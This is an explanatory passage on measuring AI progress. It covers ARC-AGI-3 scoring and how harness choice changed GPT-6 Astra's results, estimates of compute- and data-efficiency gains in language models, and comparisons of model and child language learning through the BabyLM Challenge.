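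Evidence also suggests that the puzzles measured something scaling alone did not provide. Language models that answer without reasoning first did badly on ARC-AGI-1 even as they grew, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that they still did badly in March 2026. Progress came with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. This looks like an improvement in method, though those models also used far more inference compute.

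### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including an undo. The player gets no instructions and has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers checked that the games differed from one another using a practical measure related to algorithmic complexity. If one program could play two games and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

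The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. Each action shows the player a little more of the game, so the count approximates experience in Chollet's sense. It also allows a direct comparison with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the release, hoped that this would be the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. For each level that the system completes,

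level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game. To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle person, or the slower of the two in the middle. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the version above.

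Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more, and the weights in a five-level game total 15. Suppose a system takes twice the baseline number of actions on level 1, matches the baseline on level 2, beats it by enough to reach the cap on level 3, and then fails to complete level 4. Its level scores are 0.25, 1, 1.15, 0 and 0, so its game score is (0.25 + 2 + 3.45) / 15, or 38%. A second cap prevents a game score from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6 / 15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

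A system can therefore score 25% by completing every level with twice as many actions as the baseline, so the score isn't the share of games solved. An average person wouldn't score 100% either, because the baseline for a level leaves out anyone who failed it. When the foundation says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

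### Two scores for the same model

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set, the 55 games the foundation uses to test commercial models. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same set, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The harness sends the model each new frame, returns the model's chosen action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

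OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. It kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes, and once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began dropping the oldest part. OpenAI wrote a version that kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, a method it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a better score, but it already used these settings in its own products.

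ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are in the table.

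| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scores 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than Astra's best result on the Standard harness. More effort made the runs cheaper in most cases, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns. The Provider Adapter cost less than the Standard harness at every level of effort, so higher spending doesn't explain its higher score.

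The press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had also published the comparison, later explained that the two figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Scores from the Standard harness are better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move. Neither harness contains strategies for particular games. With a hand-built harness that did, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The 97.1% owed much to the people who designed the strategy, and the foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard.

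### What Astra's efficiency does and doesn't include

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This looks much more like working out the rules than trying moves at random. Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

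The action count leaves out inference compute. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, or simulate thousands of possible futures, without any penalty to its score. If the $18,817 run played each of the 55 games once, it cost about $342 per game. The human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Prices are a crude comparison, since the human figure mostly covers people's time, but Astra clearly did not match people on every kind of efficiency. The foundation's competition does limit compute. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries run offline on a single graphics processor for nine hours, while researchers who test commercial models on the public games face no such limit.

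Astra's priors are also unknown. The public games had been available for more than five months, and a developer could have generated similar ones for practice. The foundation tries to keep systems prepared specially for the benchmark off the official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Practice on similar games would raise Astra's priors and lower the generalization difficulty of the private games, so its score on Chollet's formula could be modest even though its score on his benchmark is nearly perfect. Practice is less likely to explain the whole benchmark score, because the private games have unfamiliar mechanics.

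A system could also learn small grid games very efficiently but learn other things poorly. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most other problems. Chollet argued in 2019 that a machine able to solve his puzzles would probably handle a wide range of human tasks, partly because people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental work. But that correlation comes from people, and his own chess example shows why it may not hold for machines. He called his claim "highly speculative" and listed the lack of evidence about what the test predicts as one of its weaknesses. ARC Prize describes Astra's result as meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

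SuperARC, a rival test by Hector Zenil and co-authors, uses sequences of symbols instead of puzzles and games. A system must predict what comes next in a sequence or write a program that reproduces it. A short program suggests that the system found the underlying rule, while one that simply prints the sequence does not compress it. Anyone can generate new sequences, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. Zenil's team found that newer language models did not reliably do better than older ones and often wrote programs that just printed the sequence. The team's own method, which looks for short programs, beat the language models on short binary sequences. Those sequences are a narrow set of tasks, and the method has an advantage because it draws on the same theory of algorithmic probability as the test. Like ARC-AGI-3, SuperARC does not account for the data and compute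 used in training.

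## Measuring how much compute a capability needs

To measure a compute-efficiency gain, researchers train models of several sizes with an older method and plot each model's loss or benchmark score against its training compute, then do the same with a newer method. Each method produces a curve, and the horizontal distance between the curves at a chosen level of performance gives the gain. The compute axis is logarithmic, so this distance represents a ratio. If the older method reaches a certain loss at 10²⁴ FLOP and the newer one reaches it at 2 × 10²³, the gain is a factor of 5.

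Multiplying a model's training compute by this gain gives its effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to match the model. If the gain is 5, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forecasters like this quantity because it combines the effects of bigger training runs and better methods in one number.

The measured gain can depend heavily on the level of performance chosen as the target. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made better methods look less important, since early models could have reached it with a little more compute. With a much harder target, better methods would seem to explain almost all of the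 progress, because the early models might never have reached it.

### The scaling-law formula

For language models, researchers often describe the curve with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. In the original fit, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore reduces A/Nᵃ by about 21%, and doubling the data reduces B/Dᵇ by about 18%. The constants depend on the text and on how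 the developers divide it into tokens, so losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

We can use the formula to measure a real improvement in method. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.094 + 0.433, or about 2.22, and most of the avoidable part comes from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended smaller models and much more text. By their rule, a model with 3.2 billion parameters trained on 182 billion tokens reaches the same loss with only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The compute-efficiency gain is 1.3 × 10²² divided by 3.5 × 10²¹, or 3.7. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated the same figure for this change in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

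### Estimates from released models

Most estimates of yearly progress come from models that companies have already released. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) multiplied N and D in the scaling law by factors that grow exponentially with the year of release, so a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it does. They fitted this to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64.

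Their formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, the lead researcher, called this potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

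Ho and colleagues reported a sixfold yearly gain in 2025, with a range from 1 to 50. The range is wide mostly because k, their measure of how much scaling raises capability, differed between model families. It was 0.18 for the first LLaMA family and 0.20 for LLaMA 2, which imply yearly gains of about 5 and 4. For LLaMA 3.1 it was only 0.12, which implies that better methods account for more of the improvement and that the yearly gain is 20. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain this low value and trusted it less than the others.

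The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after some model first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line. A weighted average gave 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

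The lines differ widely because each is based on only a few models. At an index score of 45, the compute needed appears to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year, based on models released within seven months of each other. At a score of 50, it falls by a factor of 2. Critics suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the author left both out, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and many use much more inference compute, which the measure doesn't count. The author expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

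Distillation is one reason catching up is easier than moving ahead. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Distillation would not have produced a model much better than BERT, so this apparent gain of 30 times or more applies only to catching up. A fast catch-up rate means that others will soon be able to afford a capability that only the richest laboratories have today, but it is poor evidence of how fast the best models will improve.

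Ho's best guess, including reasoning and other later stages of training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He adds that his answer might vary from day to day.

### Parameters and prices

Some measures of efficiency replace training compute with something easier to observe. The densing law, which researchers at Tsinghua University proposed in 2024, uses model size. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 16 billion has a density of 4. They found that the best density among open models was doubling roughly every three months, or about 16-fold a year.

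A developer can raise density without a better method, by training the same small model on far more text, which is brute-force scaling, or by distilling a larger model. Density is useful to someone who wants to run a good model on a phone, because the number of parameters largely determines how much memory the model takes up.

The price of a given capability is another substitute for measuring compute directly. Gundlach and colleagues studied it in *Price of Progress*, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses. They looked only at open models so that changes in competition would not distort the prices. They then divided out the falling cost of hardware, which left an improvement of about threefold a year.

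This is close to the threefold yearly gain in training, and to the gain of about fourfold that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the price figure measures how cheaply a finished model runs, not how efficiently it was trained, and that distillation explains most of the improvement.

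### Which improvements saved the compute

The threefold yearly estimate compounds to a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of that gain through ablations, in which they replaced components of a modern model one at a time with their predecessors and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Their model was a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters.

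Most of the gains were small. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. A newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave a factor of 1.67 over the oldest kind. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44, and different schedules for slowing learning changed the result by less than 5%.

The gains also don't multiply. Based on separate tests, reverting four components together should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but it raised it by only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part may work worse in a modern design than in its original one, so testing parts separately exaggerates their value. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better datasets, they could explain a factor of only about 76 at small scale, which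 left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

They found a possible explanation by comparing whole curves. Before transformers, many of the best language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. As compute C increased, the avoidable loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the modern transformer. By these fits, a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP reaches a loss of about 5.4, and an LSTM needs 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match it, so the gain is 6.3. Because the transformer's curve is steeper, the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute.

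Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute contributes the factor of 3.7 calculated above, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. Measured in logarithms, 88% of the total comes from the first two changes, whose benefit grows with scale. A transformer with several of the original 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so later refinements did little to steepen the curve.

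### Why efficiency and scaling are hard to separate

We can separate the gains from better methods and from scaling if a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, as is usually assumed. If a method always needs a third of the compute, we can credit it with a factor of 3 and attribute the rest of the improvement to scaling. This doesn't work if the factor grows with the amount of compute. A laboratory that adopted transformers and then only trained bigger ones would seem to improve its methods every year, because its efficiency relative to LSTMs would rise with scale.

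How fast progress seems to be then depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a constant factor of 2, so it doesn't grow. Anyone claiming rapid efficiency gains therefore needs to state which older method they are comparing against and at what amount of compute. Comparing with last year's method at the same amount of compute would show whether anyone had found a better method since.

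The LSTM runs behind this argument used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching a 2023 budget means extrapolating across about five powers of ten, which Epoch AI calls heroic. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 would become 485 or 35,860, even with the curve held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The direction of the result seems more secure than its size, since the transformer's advantage already grows within the range the team tested.

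Scale could also matter more than these experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a fixed gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found the gain grows with compute. They disagree about its size, with one putting it at 7 for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, because a small model may almost never solve a hard problem, which leaves training with few or no successful attempts to strengthen.

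### How much better data contributes

Better data could also be the missing factor. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest dataset was much larger than the oldest and used a trained program to select useful text.

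Used together, the newest recipe and data gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is well below the 44-fold gain we would get by multiplying 12 by 3.7. Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit most from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to spare for anything else. They also argue that many newer designs are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, which a test with small models can't measure.

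Better data makes a compute-efficiency gain harder to interpret, because some of that data comes from human work that a FLOP count leaves out. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, one of the firms supplying such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. A model that needs a tenth of the compute may therefore have had a better learning method or much more human help.

A public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun removes most of these complications. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed dataset falls to 3.28. The fastest run on eight graphics processors holds the record. Everyone uses the same data and aims for the same loss, so nobody can win by choosing better text or training a larger model.

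From GPT-2 in 2019 to the records of 2026, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This is much slower than the threefold estimate, as we would expect if the largest gains come from better data and from methods that help most at large scale. Almost all the time saved since the competition began in 2024 came from doing fewer operations, so a count of FLOP includes most of the improvement. Faster software contributed only a factor of about 1.1. The competition has its own bias, though, because contestants can find tricks that work only at this size. Its founder says that some of the winning ideas probably won't help larger models.

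### Forecasting when spending on compute slows

Forecasters multiply the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly efficiency gain to get the growth in effective compute. Suppose training compute for the best models grows fivefold a year, the top of an earlier Epoch AI estimate of four to five. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. Because the factors multiply, we use logarithms to divide the growth between them. Compute's share is ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3), or 59%.

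The table repeats this calculation for gains of 6 and 60. It also shows how long the same growth in effective compute would take if compute only doubled each year, or stopped growing.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute in a year | Compute's share | Time for the same growth if compute doubles yearly | Time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15-fold | 59% | 18 months | 30 months |
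| 6 | 30-fold | 47% | 16 months | 23 months |
| 60 | 300-fold | 28% | 14 months | 17 months |

Freezing compute would cut the pace of progress by more than half with a gain of 3, by nearly half with a gain of 6, and by a little over a quarter with a gain of 60. MIRI's highest figure measures catch-up, so it would be more appropriate for estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's best model. Someone who applied it to the best models instead would conclude that they could keep improving quickly without more spending.

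The table also assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing. This is doubtful because some efficiency gains depend on scale. Using figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold shrinks to 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about half the progress on a logarithmic scale. If the same were true today, freezing compute would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 1.7-fold, and the growth that used to take one year would take nearly five.

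The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit AI by capping training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If methods improve threefold a year regardless of scale, a run at the cap in five years would match a run with 243 times as much compute today. If half of that improvement, again measured in logarithms, depended on larger runs, it would match a run with only about 16 times as much, and the cap would remain useful for longer.

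However, past gains at a fixed amount of compute may be a poor guide to future ones. Forethought points out that today's larger training runs may have made possible useful methods that nobody has found yet, so progress could continue for some time without more compute. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved during a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. If so, a slowdown in spending on compute might matter less than the table suggests, as long as companies kept paying for data.

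## Measuring how much data a capability needs

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the web's text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training (the initial training on text) quadruples each year. If both trends continue, developers will have far more compute than text to use it on, and methods for learning more from the same text will be more useful than methods for saving compute.

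The data-efficiency gain works like the compute-efficiency gain, but with training tokens instead of operations. If a new method reaches a certain loss with 100 million tokens and the older one needs 500 million, the gain is 5. In general,

data-efficiency gain = D′ / D

where D is the number of tokens the new method used and D′ is the number the older method would need for the same loss. D counts unique tokens, so reading the same text again doesn't increase it. Researchers usually fix D, lower the loss by any means they can find, and estimate D′ by training the older method on several larger amounts of text.

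### Learning more from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline was the usual response to a shortage of text, training a bigger model for several epochs, or full passes through the text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeating text for up to four epochs worked almost as well as training on new text.

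The benefit fades with more epochs and then reverses, because the models overfit, memorising details of the training text that don't help them predict other text. Adding parameters had the same problem, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The standard method never got below a loss of 3.75, even with unlimited compute.

The first improvement was stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up. Developers normally set its strength to 0.1, but the best setting for the largest models here was about 30 times higher. With that change, bigger models were better again, and the loss followed

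L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters should reach about 3.47, and even an infinitely large one couldn't get below 3.43.

The second improvement was to train an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Each model starts with different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order, so the models make different mistakes. One theory is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful clues in the data, while the models in an ensemble pick up different ones. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size.

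| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Gain, extrapolated to unlimited size | Gain of the best models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong regularisation | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Regularisation and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The often-quoted 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency is an extrapolation to an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a 3.75-fold gain.

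Loss falls slowly as data grows, so a modest drop in loss is equivalent to a large increase in data. In the team's fits, about 1.9 of the loss is irreducible, and the rest shrinks roughly in proportion to D^−0.235, where D is the amount of data. The standard method leaves 3.75 − 1.9, or 1.85, of avoidable loss, and the best method, ensembling, leaves 3.17 − 1.9, or 1.27. The ratio of the two is 1.46, and raising it to the power 1/0.235 gives a data-efficiency gain of about 5 times. Small errors in the loss produce large errors in this estimate. If the limit for ensembles were 3.22 instead of 3.17, the gain would be about 4.2 times.

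All the methods had nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the gain would stay about the same with more text. But the team tested only four amounts of data, up to 1.6 billion tokens. Commercial models train on trillions, so applying the result to them requires extrapolating by a factor of thousands.

The lower loss carried over to question-answering tests, which the team ran only after choosing its methods. Its best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average. In another experiment, the team continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39.2%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports this as a 17.5-fold gain, but some of it came from ordinary tuning. Smaller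 batches and repeated text raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the run on 73 billion tokens did not have the same tuning.

Ensembles take a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed by distilling eight models into one with an eighth of their combined parameters, which kept 83% of the improvement.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

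The NanoGPT speedrun rewards reaching a fixed loss quickly. In February 2026, the research company Q Labs started *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a contest that limits training data instead of rewarding speed. Contestants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on other text from the same source wins. The unlimited track allows up to 64 graphics processors for a week, about 100,000 times the compute needed to train a small model on the text once.

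The contest began with a gain in data efficiency of about 2.4. On 19 March Q Labs announced a gain of 10, meaning that its models had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. The table shows some of the records on the unlimited track. Where Q Labs gives only a running time, the processor hours are based on an assumed eight processors.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Processor hours |
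|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One heavily regularised model | 3.402 | 6 |
| 27 February | Eight models averaged | 3.264 | 54 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 128 |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some layers more often | 3.045 | 704 |
| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | 2,176 |

The ensemble that produced the tenfold gain had ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, or 18 billion in total. Under the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with 100 million tokens would train a model with 5 million parameters. The ensemble was 3,600 times that size.

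In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues raised the gain to 12.9 in *q0* (2026). They trained a few models for a long time and saved a copy of each every two epochs, instead of training every member from scratch. At the start of each two-epoch cycle, they raised the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. This pushed the model away from its current solution, and lowering the rate again let it settle into a new one. After a few cycles, each new copy also learned to match the previous copy's predictions while training on the real text. They then set each copy's weight automatically, using a small amount of text that none of the copies had trained on. The largest run totalled 960 epochs and produced 480 copies, with a combined loss of 2.987.

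Mandal and colleagues also report a gain of 16 based on accuracy in three question-answering tests, but this figure is less reliable. An ordinary ensemble averaged 64.4% on those tests, which they convert to a gain of 12.2, and the largest run averaged 66.0%. The two gains therefore reflect a difference of 1.6 percentage points in accuracy, and the standard error on each test is at least a point. On one of the tests, the gain fell from 17 to 14.7 when the team increased the number of epochs from 256 to 960.

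The Slowrun's 12.9 is not comparable with the 5.17 from Kim and colleagues, because they used different baselines. Kim and colleagues tuned their baseline and trained it on the same text repeatedly. The Slowrun's baseline is nanochat, a standard training recipe that appears to make only one pass through the text. Four passes are nearly as good as four times as much text, so the Slowrun's gain would probably be much smaller against a baseline that repeated the text.

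### Saving data by spending compute

The Slowrun's gains required a great deal of compute. In the largest run, models processed 100 million tokens 960 times, for a total of 96 billion. A baseline that needs 12.9 times the data would process 1.29 billion tokens in one pass. If the models were the same size, the run used about 74 times as much compute as the baseline to save about 92% of the data. The run also applied 10 of its 30 layers five times for each token, which raises the factor to roughly 170. A method can therefore greatly improve data efficiency while making compute efficiency much worse.

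The ensemble complicates the contrast between learning better and brute-force scaling. It learns more efficiently than the baseline by Chollet's measure, which counts information but not computation, but someone who defines brute force as using enormous amounts of compute would call it a clear case of brute force. Q Labs would probably not object to either description, since it says it wants methods that turn more compute into better models.

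However, compute alone would not have produced these results. The standard method gets worse with too many epochs, so using the extra compute required a different method. The contest also has a track that limits training to one hour on eight processors. Compute there was nearly constant, but better methods reduced the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. By 18 March a single model trained for 59 minutes had reached 3.252, beating the first eight-model ensemble, which had taken 6 hours and 44 minutes. Better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, with no extra text. Similarly, Mandal and colleagues needed about 56 epochs to match an ordinary ensemble trained for 256.

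The total gain therefore comes from both better methods and more compute, and only a comparison at fixed compute can separate them. Each record also required a lower loss on the same text, so some of the changes may work better on that text than on other texts.

Critics of the Slowrun have pointed out that a company with spare compute could also use it to generate synthetic data. One of the contest's founders, posting as sdpmas in the forum thread *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), replied that this doesn't work for everything. He argued that robotics and biology companies would gladly use a thousand times more compute if it brought much better results, but that nobody knows how to get those results. The Slowrun's approach also seems most useful in fields like these, where there is little data, because a company that already trains on 10 trillion tokens would struggle to find the compute to repeat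 them 960 times.

### Counting how often a model needs to see a fact

Average loss doesn't show which parts of the text a model learned well. To find out, researchers can count how often each of many facts appears in the training text, then test the trained model on those facts. They plot the share it answers correctly against the number of appearances.

Suppose two models train on the same text, and both know 95% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times. The first model also knows half of the facts that appeared ten times, but a fact must appear 40 times before the second model has the same chance of knowing it. The first model is therefore four times as data-efficient on rare facts, although a test of common facts would give both the same score. Rare facts are more revealing because almost any method can learn a fact that appears a thousand times.

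The method requires access to the training text, which rules out most commercial models. The count is also approximate, because the search may miss a fact that is worded differently, and a model may infer a fact that no document states. For example, a model can infer that someone was born in France from a document that gives her birthplace as Lyon.

### Comparing models with children

Children are the usual example of efficient learning. By age five, they have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children need fewer than 100 million words to acquire language and that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The gap can be even wider,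 since a model trained on 10 trillion tokens is trained on about 7.5 trillion words, 75,000 times the 100 million estimated as the upper limit for children.

A data-efficiency gain means reaching the same capability with less data, but these ratios compare learners with different capabilities. A model that has read trillions of words can explain contract law and write software, which no five-year-old can do. For a fairer comparison, researchers have to choose one ability and measure how much language each learner needs to acquire it.

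The BabyLM Challenge has made it possible to measure how much data a model needs to learn grammar. Since 2023 its organisers have invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual adults score close to 90%.

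The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. If each tenfold increase in data added another 5 points, it would reach 90% with about 630 million words, roughly 13 times what a five-year-old has heard. This rough extrapolation from two scores suggests that the gap for this kind of grammar is about one order of magnitude, rather than three or four.

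The gap seems much larger for other kinds of language ability. On a test of rare constructions that children master after hearing few examples, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. On forming questions, models hardly beat chance with any amount of data up to 100 million words. More text didn't consistently help, so we can't estimate how much they would need.

Several things also make the models look more efficient than they are. Most of the models in the review trained on their text between 3 and 10 times, while a child hears each sentence once. The best models fill in a gap using the words on both sides of it, and the best model that only predicts the next word scored 75% with 100 million words. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by a language model that had trained on far more than 100 million words. As with distillation, the word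 limit doesn't count that other model's training data.

The type of language made little difference. A model trained on 4.3 million words from conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as one trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children learn in different ways. If so, we might learn little about children's learning even from a model that matched a child's score on the same number of words.

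The third BabyLM Challenge, in 2025, capped the number of words a model could process during training, counting repetitions, at ten times the limit on dataset size. The year before, training for more epochs had produced better results, which gave teams with more computing power an advantage. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute no longer fully predicted performance under the cap. New training objectives and architectures worked best. Many teams presented the text in a planned order, which was less effective.

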